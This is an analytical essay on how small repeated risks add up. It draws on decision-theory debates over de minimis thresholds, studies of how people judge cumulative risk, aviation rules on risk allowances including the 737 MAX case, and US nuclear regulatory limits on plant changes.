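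Nicholas Smith had offered a different reason in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014). He argued that choosing is a practical activity, and that no practical activity can require infinite precision. A carpenter works to a tolerance, and a rational person may do the same with probabilities. Ordinary morality may need a similar tolerance. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that ignoring small chances allows absolutist moral theories to guide people in risky situations. Otherwise, someone with an absolute duty never to kill an innocent person could never drive a car.

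Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that it is sometimes reasonable to round a very small probability down to zero when the evidence cannot support a definite figure. This is the most plausible defence of rounding down, but it doesn't cover split risks. The mugger's one-in-a-trillion chance is small because nobody has any evidence for it, whereas the risk of a single inspection or component is often small because engineers divided a well-measured risk among thousands of parts. Lewis (2023), in *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points out that civil engineers keep building collapses down to perhaps 1 per million structure-years through careful design, manufacture, maintenance and operation, each of which makes only a tiny difference. If inspectors ignored contributions that small, they would have no reason to inspect anything.

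A defender of the rule can avoid the problems of the wheel and the 5,000 towns by applying it to whole courses of action. The woman would then consider all two million offers together, see that they add up to certain death, and refuse. But it is hard to decide what counts as one course of action. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* repeats an estimate that cyclists run a one-in-a-million chance of death for every 35 miles they ride. For someone who rides 3,500 miles a year, the risk is 1 in 10,000 a year and about 1 in 250 over forty years. Under a rule that ignores risks below 1 in 1,000, the cyclist may ignore the risk of a ride or a year but not the risk of a lifetime, and the rule doesn't specify which period to use. A natural choice is the longest plan the person is deciding on, but then someone who plans one year at a time for forty years may ignore the risk every year.

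The difficulty is worse when many people act. Parfit imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment. Either shot alone would have been fatal. Given what the other did, neither left the victim worse off, yet both acted wrongly. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it harms nobody by itself. This principle lets us condemn the acts of 5,000 councils without treating them as one decision-maker, but it doesn't determine how much of the risk each council may impose.

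Martin Smith (not Nicholas) has proposed defining negligible risks by how abnormal they are, meaning how much special explanation they would need if they happened. On this scale, at least one abnormal event in 1,000 steps is no more abnormal than one in a single step. The rule then gives the same answer for one town and for 5,000, but only because the risk never accumulates. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2023) gives three arguments against the proposal, all aimed at its reliance on a de minimis principle. Aven and Seif also defend the principle, as a useful way to handle risk in practice, and *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren 2022) replies to them.

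In practice, regulators may need less foresight than Lundgren and Stefánsson's dilemma suggests, because an upper bound on the number of later exposures may be enough. If at most 10,000 chemicals will ever come on to the market, and the regulator wants the total risk below 1%, each chemical can be allowed a risk of 1 in a million. Aviation regulators reason in a similar way about the whole life of an aircraft. But this allowance is a share of a total risk budget, so it works only while somebody keeps count of the chemicals.

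### How people judge repeated risks

Most people are bad at working out how a repeated risk adds up. *Understanding Cumulative Risk* describes a drug with a 5% risk of a harmful side effect each year, or 22% over five years. In one study it cites, only one or two people in a hundred answered such a question correctly. It also cites Shaklee and Fischhoff (1990), *The Psychology of Contraceptive Surprises*, as evidence that very few people get such sums right. Manufacturers and doctors usually give contraceptive failure rates per year, but a method that fails 5% of users each year will fail about 40% of them over ten years.

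People make mistakes about risk in both directions. Ela (2017) reports that young adults tend to overestimate the risk of pregnancy from one act of unprotected sex and underestimate the risk from repeated acts. De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues found in *Cumulative risk judgments and choice* that people judging flood risk fell into two groups. One severely underestimated the cumulative risk, and the other moderately overestimated it. The group that underestimated it also took more chances when choosing whether to insure.

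Telling people the total risk might help. The seat-belt experiment of the 1970s suggested so, but it measured only intentions. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, tested the idea with money in six online experiments. In the first, 1,076 people each had $95 and chose 15 times between losing $0.45 for certain and taking a 1% chance of losing $45. Half read that the gamble had a 1% chance of a loss per play, and the other half read that it had a 26% chance of at least one loss in 30 plays. After each round, everyone learned whether the gamble would have lost.

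In the first round, 58% of people shown the single-play figure chose the certain loss, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those shown the 30-play figure. In both groups, the share choosing the gamble rose by about one point per round until participants saw a loss. The gap between the groups did not close over the rounds or disappear after a loss. In a second experiment, with 2,076 people, the certain loss became a flood-insurance premium, and the gap was 15 points. In a fourth, with 1,019 people who lived in flood-prone areas, it was only 6 points. These people were already keener to insure, at 72%, and the experiment also tested whether the effect would persist when participants saw the annual figure alongside the 30-year one.

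| Experiment | Participants | Chose the certain loss, single-play or annual figure | Added by the 30-play or 30-year figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract gamble | 1,076 | 58% | 12 points |
| Flood insurance | 2,076 | 62% | 15 points |
| Flood insurance, earnings carried over between rounds | 1,051 | 56% | 13 points |
| Flood insurance, residents of flood-prone areas | 1,019 | 72% | 6 points |

These results show that how officials state a risk changes what people do, even after repeated experience. They are weaker evidence that the larger figure leads to better decisions. The certain loss of $0.45 equals the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing $45, so neither choice was a mistake. Participants also knew that they would play fewer than 25 rounds. Only about one in a hundred played for real money, and in the first experiment their payment depended on one randomly chosen round. The 26%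 figure thus described a larger risk than any of them ran. It would be accurate for a homeowner with a 30-year mortgage, but few people in that position act on it. Only 17% of the residents whom Hurricane Harvey hit hardest in 2017 had flood insurance.

### If every step is worth its risk

An economist could object that the total risk is the wrong thing to worry about. If the benefit of each step outweighs its risk, the same is true of the whole sequence, and risks that people have already survived no longer matter. This argument is correct given its assumptions.

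Let each step bring a benefit b and carry a chance p of a catastrophe that costs L and ends the activity. A step is worth taking if b is larger than p × L. The second step happens only if the first passes safely, the third only if the first two do, and so on, so each step's expected net benefit shrinks by a further factor of 1 − p. Adding up n steps gives

value of the sequence = (b − p × L) × [1 − (1 − p)^n] / p

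The term in square brackets is the cumulative risk, which is always positive. So if one step is worth taking, any number of steps is too, however high the cumulative risk gets. With b = 2, L = 1,000 and p = 1 in 1,000, one step has a net value of 1. A thousand steps have a net value of 632 and a cumulative risk of 63%. If the activity continues until the catastrophe happens, which it eventually will, the net value is 1,000, because people gain 2,000 in benefits on average before they lose 1,000.

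Someone who has taken 700 safe steps also faces the same choice as at the beginning, and so has no reason to stop at 63% or any other total. Societies treat driving similarly. They know that thousands of people will die on the roads, and most of them judge the journeys worth it.

Paul Samuelson made a related argument in *Risk and Uncertainty: A Fallacy of Large Numbers* (1963). He had offered a colleague a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept 100 such bets. Samuelson proved that these choices are inconsistent for an expected-utility maximiser, someone who always picks the option with the highest average satisfaction, if he would refuse the single bet at any level of wealth. Such a person would refuse the 100th bet when it came. Knowing this, he would treat the 99th as the last and refuse it too, and so on back to the first. By the same reasoning,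 an expected-utility maximiser who would accept one bet at any level of wealth must also accept 100 independent ones.

A limit on probability alone doesn't meet the objection's main condition, because it checks only whether a step's risk is small and not whether the step is worth that risk. A useless activity with a hazard of 0.1 passes if it is split into small enough pieces, just as a useful one does. Splitting wouldn't work against a cost-benefit test. If the expected loss from the whole activity, H × L, is larger than its total benefit B, dividing both by n shows that every piece fails as well. But the test works only if reviewers credit each piece with just its own share of the benefit. A company that justifies each small release by the value of the whole product could pass them all. Reviewers must also be able to measure a risk as small as H/n, because rounding it to zero amounts to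 applying a de minimis rule.

The test also has to include everybody's losses. Suppose a company gains 2 from each step, and each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would lose the company 500 and everyone else 9,500. The company's own expected loss is 0.5 per step, so each step looks profitable to it and it would willingly take a thousand. The total expected loss, including the company's, is 10 per step, which exceeds the gain of 2 even on the first step.

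Taking some steps creates pressure to take later ones. In the earlier example of a risk that starts at 1 in 1,000 and grows by 1% with every step, a benefit of 2 per step and a loss of 1,000 in a catastrophe make the first 70 steps worth taking, for an expected net gain of about 38. A prudent operator would stop there. But if customers have come to depend on the activity by then, or competitors would continue anyway, the operator may carry on to the 300th step, for an expected net loss of about 450. Judging the early steps only by their own risks and benefits leaves out this pressure. A full calculation would include it, but would require a forecast of the whole sequence, which the rule of judging one step at a time was meant to avoid.

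The loss may be larger than it looks if the catastrophe ends all later choices. Suppose it would also destroy a future worth 5,000 that people would have kept by never beginning. The loss is then 6,000, the expected loss from each step is 6, and a benefit of 2 no longer justifies the step. Nassim Taleb and colleagues go further in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They call an irreversible total loss *ruin*, and argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool when ruin would be global, because repeated exposure to any fixed chance of it eventually makes it certain. Their argument is strongest when the risk per step stays constant, since the cumulative risk can stay below a fixed limit forever if the risk per step falls fast enough. Treating ruin as infinitely bad also leads to paralysis, because refusing a technology usually carries some tiny chance of ruin too. Treating the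 loss as large but finite avoids that problem and gives much the same practical advice.

When the possible gains have no limit, expected value becomes a doubtful guide even to choices about one's own life. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and continues in the same way. Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by almost ten, but after 50,000 trades the chance of getting even one extra day is about 2 in 10^22.

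They call a theory *reckless* if it makes every trade acceptable, and *timid* if at some point a tiny increase in risk outweighs any gain, however large. A fixed limit on total risk is timid, since once the limit is reached, it rules out any further step whatever the benefit. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that avoiding recklessness also has serious drawbacks, including judgements that are either inconsistent between similar gambles or absurdly sensitive to small differences. Supporters of a limit can answer that the gains are rarely a million times larger at each step, but they cannot claim that a limit has no drawbacks.

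It also matters whether people should apply their caution to each choice or to all of them together. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019), the philosopher Johanna Thoma examined theories that allow a rational person to give extra weight to the worst outcomes. She argued that, on common assumptions, rational people are guided by their attitudes to whole courses of action over time. When they judge a long series of small independent bets as a whole, gains and losses nearly even out, and these theories give almost the same advice as expected utility. Samuelson's colleague had only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money on 100 bets, so refusing one bet but wanting a hundred is natural for someone who cares about the whole series.

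Looking at the whole series has the opposite effect when the catastrophe can happen only once. A cautious person might accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 but refuse 1,000 such steps, because the catastrophe then has a 63% chance of happening and no later gain can make up for it. Thoma returned to the question in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), which concerns machines that make risky choices on people's behalf. A user might want the machine to treat each choice as a single decision, while its designer or a regulator can see the combined effect of the choices that all such machines make. If reasonable people can differ in how cautious they are, the user and the designer can disagree about the same step without either of them miscalculating.

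## Aviation: a risk allowance for the whole life of an aircraft

Aviation regulators start from a total risk for the whole life of an aircraft and divide it into two shares. The larger share covers risks that engineers accept in the design, and the other covers defects that nobody knew about when the aircraft entered service. Both depend on assumed numbers, such as how many things can go wrong and how often crews will cope. One of those numbers was wrong for the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months.

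### Where one in a billion comes from

Rule 25.1309, numbered the same in Europe and the United States, covers the systems of large airliners, such as flight controls and electrical power. Engineers list each *failure condition*, a dangerous state of the aircraft that one or more failures can cause. The limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour applies separately to each catastrophic condition, one that would stop the aircraft from flying on and landing safely.

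The usual derivation of this limit starts from accident history. Large aircraft once had a serious accident about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed 1 in 10 million per hour for all system failures together. But nobody could check a design against that total until engineers had analysed every system. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

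1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The figure of 100 is a round number, assumed rather than counted. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would comply on every condition but have three times the intended total risk. In practice many conditions fall well below the limit, which leaves some margin if there are more than 100.

No flight test could confirm a rate this low. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without the failure, which 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years to accumulate. Engineers instead calculate the rate by combining the failure rates of separate parts. The calculated rate is too low if the failure of one part can also disable another.

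For this reason, regulators do not rely on the number alone. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, told designers to assume that any single element could fail during any flight, "regardless of its probability", and that the aircraft must still be able to fly on and land. Designers also had to assume further failures during the same flight, unless they could show that the combination was extremely improbable. For single failures, this is the reverse of a de minimis rule, because none is too unlikely to consider. The current edition, *AC 25.1309-1B*, also has a chapter on how the probability of a failure condition should relate to its severity.

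### How long a known defect may fly

An aircraft can meet all these requirements when it is certified and still turn out to be unsafe. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM 21.A.3B(b) Determination of an unsafe condition* explains that every certification assumes that components will be as reliable as engineers predicted, that crews will apply procedures correctly, and that airlines will follow the maintenance instructions. When experience contradicts one of these assumptions, the authority has to order a correction. If an aircraft system has a fault, the authority assumes that the aircraft is unsafe unless someone can show that it still meets the original safety objectives at the failure rates seen in service.

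The order is an *airworthiness directive*, which airlines must obey. Under the UK CAA's *21.A.3B Airworthiness directives*, the authority must issue one when an unsafe condition exists in one aircraft and is likely to exist or develop in others. The company that holds the design approval then proposes a fix. Designing, approving and fitting it can take months, so the authority must decide whether the aircraft may fly in the meantime. Grounding all the affected aircraft at once would remove the risk, but would also stop whole fleets for defects that add very little risk.

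European guidance, known as GM 21.A.3B(d)(4), answers this question with a budget for each aircraft. The target is at most one catastrophe per 10 million flight hours from faults in the aircraft. For an aircraft that flies 60,000 hours before retirement, this is a lifetime risk of 0.6%. Three quarters of that, or 0.45%, belongs to the design. The remaining quarter, 0.15%, belongs to defects that come to light in service. The guidance assumes ten such defects in an aircraft's life, so each may add 0.015%, or 1.5 in 10,000:

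1/10,000,000 × 1/4 × 1/10 × 60,000 = 0.00015

Dividing this allowance by the extra risk per hour gives the *reaction time*, the number of hours the aircraft may fly before it must be repaired. The table converts these hours into calendar time for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year.

| Extra risk from the defect, per flight hour | Hours allowed before repair | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in a million | 75 | 9 days |
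| 1 in a million | 150 | 18 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 | 6 months |
| 1 in 100 million | 15,000 | 5 years |
| 1 in 400 million | 60,000 | 20 years, the aircraft's whole life |

The allowance is a share of the total risk accepted over an aircraft's life, so an aircraft that will fly 30,000 hours gets half the allowance of one that will fly 60,000. At a catastrophe risk of 1 in a million per hour, the aircraft with the shorter life may fly for 75 hours.

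Reserving a quarter of the target for defects keeps them from dominating the total. If an aircraft spent a tenth of its life with ten times the normal risk, its average risk would almost double. Under the guidance, all ten defects together may add at most a third to the risk from the design.

The two budgets are not fully consistent. A hundred failure conditions at 1 in a billion per hour each add up to 1 in 10 million per hour, which is the entire lifetime target and leaves nothing for defects. The guidance allows the design only 0.75 in 10 million, which has to cover structural failures as well as systems. The design therefore stays within its share only if most failure conditions are less likely than their individual limit allows.

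### Two further limits

The allowance alone would permit some very dangerous flights. An aircraft with a defect that carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per hour could fly for an hour and a half before using up the allowance of 0.00015. The passengers on that flight would face a thousand times the normal target risk. The aircraft's lifetime average would still look acceptable, but that doesn't protect passengers who are aboard only once. The guidance therefore also sets a ceiling of 2 in a million per flight hour, 20 times the target. Above it, the aircraft should not fly, even if it has used none of its allowance.

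The allowance also does not depend on the size of the fleet. If 5,000 aircraft share a defect and each uses its full allowance of 0.00015, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.75 and the chance of at least one is 53%. The guidance therefore limits the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the affected fleet during the repair period to 0.1. This limit is the stricter one for fleets of more than about 670 aircraft (0.1 / 0.00015). In a fleet of 5,000, it allows each aircraft a risk of only 0.00002. If the risk is 1 in a million per hour, the aircraft must be repaired within an average of 20 hours instead of 150.

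The fleet limit applies to each defect separately. If a fleet has ten defects and each uses the full 0.1, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 65%. On average, a type with 667 aircraft would have about one catastrophe from defects and three from its design over 40 million flight hours. These four losses correspond to a rate of 1 in 10 million flight hours, which the guidance allows. The guidance limits how fast the risk accumulates and how it is shared between aircraft. Aviation can tolerate this accumulation because flying continues after the loss of an airliner.

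### How the FAA adds up the risk across a fleet

The FAA starts from the fleet. Its engineers use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM, to estimate how many people a known defect would kill. MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025) reported that the agency had released a new draft of its handbook, and the FAA's *PS-AIR-25-05-R1*, the accompanying draft policy, would replace the one from November 2011. In the draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, the calculation for parts that fail at a constant rate is

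expected deaths = (F × U × N × T) × CP × (FIR × EO)

F is how often the fault occurs per flight hour, U is the number of hours each aircraft flies per day, N is the number of aircraft (written Σ in the handbook) and T is the number of days. Their product is the expected number of times the fault will occur. CP is the chance that one occurrence leads to an accident, FIR is the share of people on board who would die in it, and EO is the number on board. The US National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) notes that a constant failure rate means that parts do not age. For parts that wear out, engineers use a different calculation, in which the failure rate rises with time.

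In one of the handbook's worked examples, an invented airliner has an entertainment system that can short-circuit and start a fire. Engineers found nine short circuits in 8.64 million flight hours, or about one per million hours. The fleet will average 335 aircraft, each flying 2.1 hours a day, for another 33 years, so about nine more short circuits should occur if nobody fixes the fault. A crash is assumed to kill all 150 people on board, so the expected number of deaths would exceed three if more than about 1 in 440 short circuits led to a crash.

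The handbook suggests treating a defect as a safety issue at three deaths, and engineers consider this level together with a risk of 1 in 10 million per flight hour to each person on board. Other guidelines apply during the repair period, which the FAA calls the control program. In the example, the manufacturer needs a year to prepare the fix and airlines then have two years to fit it, so the average aircraft waits two years in total. In that time, the 562 aircraft now flying should have about 0.9 short circuits between them.

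| Limit while a defect awaits repair | European guidance | Draft FAA handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Risk per flight hour | no flight above 2 in a million | urgent action above 1 in a million, no passenger flights above 1 in 100,000 |
| Risk across the fleet | 0.1 chance of a catastrophe | 3 expected deaths, or 1 if the repair is meant to prevent a second fatal crash |
| The same fleet limit, in crashes that each kill 150 | 0.1 | 0.02, or 0.0067 |
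| Share of each aircraft's lifetime risk | 1.5 in 10,000 per defect | none |

For a large airliner, the FAA's fleet figures are 5 to 15 times stricter than the European figure. But the handbook describes them as guidelines that neither limit nor compel action, and the review board that decides on a fix may also weigh other factors. The figures also apply to one condition at a time, with no limit on the total. Thirty defects, each expected to cause just under three deaths, would together be expected to cause almost 90 without any of them reaching the guideline. The European guidance does include a number of defects in its calculation, although that number is a guess.

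### The 737 MAX in December 2018

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that pushes the aircraft's nose down when it detects that the nose is too high. According to the FAA (2020), MCAS relied on a single sensor. If a pilot countered its command with the electric trim switch, the software repeated the command five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

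After a preliminary risk assessment on 5 November, the FAA concluded that it had to act urgently. Two days later, it issued an emergency directive that told crews how to respond if the stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail, began to move by itself. It called the directive an interim measure and told Boeing to correct the software.

A fuller TARAM assessment followed on 3 December. Its main results appear in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA projected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths in 30 years across a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The projection assumed that the emergency directive was in effect, that the software was not fixed, and that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake.

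An FAA review board considered the assessment on 11 December, and the agency let the aircraft keep flying, expecting Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that Boeing was aiming for 12 April. Boeing meanwhile delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, which brought the fleet to 387. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the type three days later, after satellite data and wreckage had linked the two accidents.

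The committee called the decision a gamble with public safety, and pointed out that 15 crashes in 30 years meant one every two years. That rate is for a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, but only 387 were in service. At the same rate per aircraft, those 387 would have had about one crash every 25 years, and the chance of a crash between the assessment and the end of July 2019 would have been about 2.7%. Good Morning America gives the fleet's life as about 45 years, which would lower the chance to 1.8%.

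Regulators would probably have made the same decision if they had applied the European guidance to the same projection. The risk was about 1 in 9,600 per aircraft per year, so each aircraft could have flown for 17 months before using up its allowance of 0.00015. The chance of a crash in the fleet was also well below 0.1. The draft FAA guidelines are stricter. Scaled to the same eight months, the projection implies three to five deaths, while the draft guideline is one when a repair is meant to prevent a second fatal crash. But the FAA had the 2011 edition in 2018, so the draft cannot be used to judge whether the agency broke its own guidelines.

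According to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, the government's inspector general found that an FAA analysis between the crashes had put the risk at 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, but the figure's meaning is unclear. If it is each passenger's chance of dying per hour, the risk was above the European ceiling and the fleet should not have flown. On that reading, it would also imply more than 1,000 crashes over the life of the fleet, so it cannot describe the same case as the projection of 15. It might describe the risk without the emergency directive. If the figure instead counts all deaths on board per hour an aircraft flies, each passenger's risk was nearly 200 times smaller.

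### One guess that decided the result

The estimate of 15 crashes was based on the assumption that 1 crew in 100 would fail. If ten times as many crews failed, there would be ten times as many crashes. The committee thought the assumption far too optimistic, partly because one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance expected a response within four seconds. Boeing could find no record that it had told the FAA about the test. One slow pilot does not establish a failure rate, but such a slow response would be surprising if only 1 crew in 100 failed, unless Boeing had tested many pilots.

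The table keeps the rest of the FAA's projection and changes only the share of crews who fail.

| Crews who fail | Crashes over the life of the fleet | Chance of a crash from December 2018 to July 2019 | Time until each aircraft uses up the European allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 2.7% | 17 months |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 24% | 53 days |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 74% | 11 days |

With a failure rate of 1 in 10, the European allowance would have run out in late January 2019, more than six weeks before the Ethiopian crash, even if regulators had counted time only from the day of the assessment. The chance of a crash in the fleet would also have exceeded the limit of 0.1.

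The pessimistic figure was reason for concern even if the FAA thought it unlikely. If the agency's engineers had been 90% confident that 1 crew in 100 would fail, and had seen a 10% chance that 1 in 2 would, the chance of another crash before the end of July would have been almost 10%, close to the European limit. Three quarters of that chance would have come from the 1-in-2 case. The National Academies found that neither the handbook then in force nor the order behind it explained how uncertainty in a risk estimate should affect the decision.

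The chance of a crash in the 132 days between the two accidents was only about 1% at the projected rate, but about 44% at a failure rate of 1 in 2. The crash in Ethiopia, which killed another 157 people, therefore favoured the 1 in 2 figure by nearly 40 to 1.

FAA officials defended the reasoning. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the committee that pilots are part of the system and that the agency relies on them to do certain things. He thought his staff had used the TARAM process correctly, although he said he did not know the details of the December assessment. Stephen Dickson, the FAA's administrator, testified in December 2019 that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made its decision. He later wrote to the committee that the FAA had known after the accident that a faulty sensor had set off MCAS, and that it had already decided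 to require a design change when it issued the emergency directive.

Boeing had made a similar argument about the original design. One of its officials told American Airlines pilots in November 2018 that MCAS had no single point of failure, because the software and a trained pilot worked together. On that view, the sensor's failure did not break the rule against single failures, because the crew was the backup. But until that month, Boeing had not told the pilots that MCAS existed. The FAA later required a design in which safety after any foreseeable stabiliser failure does not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

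Better data on crews would help. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reported that the inspector general found that the FAA lacked quantifiable human factors data and that its risk guidance was more than a decade old. The review concluded that the agency had waited for more detailed data after the second crash, and had not overruled staff who wanted to ground the aircraft earlier. According to HSToday, the FAA accepted all seven of the inspector general's recommendations, which included rechecking the numerical guidelines in the TARAM handbook and documenting how the agency makes major decisions such as grounding a fleet.

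### Too many defects, or defects nobody has found

The European allowance also depends on the guess that an aircraft will have ten serious defects. If it has 30, and each uses its full share, they add 0.45% to the lifetime risk instead of 0.15%. The total becomes 0.9%, which is 50% above the target. The formula gives the thirtieth defect the same allowance as the first. A regulator could correct this by keeping a running total for each aircraft type and reducing the allowance when defects come faster than expected.

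Counting defects is also difficult. After the two crashes, the FAA listed seven safety issues on the 737 MAX, including the reliance on one sensor, the repeated commands, the excessive movement of the stabiliser and a warning message that worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. A regulator who treated all seven as one defect would allow a total risk of 1.5 in 10,000, while one who treated them as seven defects could allow 10.5 in 10,000. Splitting a defect in this way has the same effect as splitting a risky activity into small steps, even if nobody intends it.

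The largest gap in the allowance is that it starts only when someone finds the defect. Suppose a defect carries a risk of 1 in a million per flight hour and goes unnoticed for three years, or 9,000 flight hours. In that time it adds 0.9% to the aircraft's risk, which is 60 times the defect's allowance and more than the target for the aircraft's whole life. Repairing it within 150 hours of discovery makes almost no difference to the total.

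Failures that give no sign are especially hard to assess. The UK CAA notes that the only data on them usually come from maintenance or crew checks, and advises engineers to make cautious estimates. It also says that defects in emergency backup systems and fire protection will often need mandatory repairs, because it is hard to show that these systems still meet their safety objectives.

At least one defect in the 737 MAX came to light only because of the review that followed its two fatal crashes. Boeing and the FAA found that a rare failure of the flight control computers could move the stabiliser, and that the pilots would have had to respond in time. Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops stabiliser commands caused by such a failure. MCAS had been in passenger service for 17 months before the Lion Air crash, and the FAA's certification engineers examined it in detail only after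 the crash.

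## Nuclear reactors: changes, outages and the record of the whole fleet

US nuclear regulators set their risk figures per reactor per year, whereas aviation regulators work out the risk allowed over an aircraft's whole life. The nuclear regulators also control how much an operator may raise the risk by altering the plant or taking equipment out of service. Each plant has its own allowance, which does not depend on how many plants there are.

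### The safety goals

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published safety goals under which a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks its neighbours face. If a neighbour's chance of dying in an accident is 1 in 2,000 a year, for example, the plant should add at most 1 in 2 million.

Checking a plant against this goal directly would require modelling the weather, the evacuation and the doses people receive, so engineers use two substitutes that are easier to calculate. *Core damage frequency* is the estimated chance per year that a reactor's fuel is severely damaged, and it stands in for the long-term risk of cancer. *Large early release frequency* is the estimated chance per year of a large escape of radioactive material before emergency measures outside the plant take effect, and it stands in for the risk of early death. The working figures are 1 in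 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release.

A reactor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year would have a 0.6% chance of it over 60 years. European regulators' target for an airliner's lifetime risk of catastrophe is also 0.6%, but core damage does not necessarily kill anyone. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the containment building held in most of the radioactive material although much of the core melted.

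The figure of 1 in 10,000 has never been a strict limit. An NRC policy paper records that in 1996 the agency's advisory committee on reactor safeguards recommended making it a fundamental safety goal. The commissioners later rejected a staff proposal to adopt even a general statement about preventing core damage as a safety goal, and the NRC told its staff to state in the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits.

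### How much a permanent change may add

Operators often ask for permission to change their plants or how they run them, for instance to test valves less often or run the reactor at higher power. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes how to support these requests with risk estimates. The operator calculates core damage frequency before and after the change with a *probabilistic risk assessment*, a model that estimates the chance of an accident from the failure rates of equipment and people.

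| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it without requiring a figure for the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

A plant with a total core damage risk of 3 in 100,000 a year could ask for an increase of 5 in a million, but a plant with a total of 2 in 10,000 could not. The limits for large early releases have the same form and are ten times lower.

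The NRC acknowledges that it could have allowed much larger increases in risk while still giving the public adequate protection. It chose the stricter policy because the estimates are uncertain and because safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry. The operator must also show that the change keeps adequate safety margins and several independent layers of protection. These layers are meant to cover unforeseen failures, which the risk model leaves out.

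The model's result also has to be an average over the uncertainty in its inputs. Suppose a plant has two identical pumps with the same unknown failure rate, which engineers think is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average chance that both fail together is about 1 in 5,500. Squaring the average failure rate of 1% would give 1 in 10,000, which is too low because it ignores that the pumps share the same rate. The guide asks operators to account for this, unless they can show that it would not affect the decision.

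### Adding up earlier changes

A limit on each change, like any limit on single steps, gives operators a reason to split a large increase in risk into smaller ones. An operator could add 5 in a million to a plant's risk through six requests of about 0.83 in a million each, none of which would require a figure for the plant's total.

To guard against this, NRC staff should track and consider the cumulative effect of changes. The operator's model should include the effects of past changes, and the operator must list the calculated effect of any approved or pending request not yet in the model. When one request contains several changes, the operator must assess them both separately and together. The operator may not offset an increase in the risk from likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with a reduction in the risk from rare ones, such as earthquakes.

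These defences make the total visible but set no limit on the sum of past increases. If the plant with a total of 3 in 100,000 made thirteen changes that each added 5 in a million, its total would reach 9.5 in 100,000. Six more changes of 0.9 in a million each, small enough that no figure for the total is required, would take it just past 1 in 10,000. Even then the NRC would not automatically refuse the next one. Under the guide, the focus should be on reducing risk when there are signs that the total may be "considerably higher" than 1 in 10,000, but the guide does not define that phrase.

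An earlier draft of the guide was stricter. As the NRC (1997) described it, the draft required that proposed increases "and their cumulative effect" be small and not cause the plant to exceed the safety goals. Plants already above 1 in 10,000 could propose only changes that did not raise the risk. The final guide still required increases to be small, but it addressed their cumulative effect in the instructions on tracking instead, and it let plants above 1 in 10,000 propose very small increases.

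Risk can also rise unnoticed in two other ways. The guide does not cover changes that operators may make without NRC approval, so these are counted in the total only when someone updates the model. The boundaries in the table are also only indicative, so an operator whose figure falls in the top band can still argue that benefits missing from the model justify treating the change as smaller. Both provisions are reasonable for a single plant with honest estimates, but they make the total depend on reviewers' judgement.

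### Equipment out of service

Risk also rises for short periods when a backup pump or generator is under repair, because the reactor has less protection. Each plant's licence sets a *completion time* for such equipment, which is how long the reactor may keep running before the operator must restore the equipment or take another step, usually shutting down.

Regulatory Guide 1.177 covers requests to lengthen these times. The NRC's 2011 edition, which supplies the figures below, limits the extra probability of core damage from a single outage to 1 in a million:

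extra probability = (core damage frequency during the outage − normal frequency) × length of the outage in years

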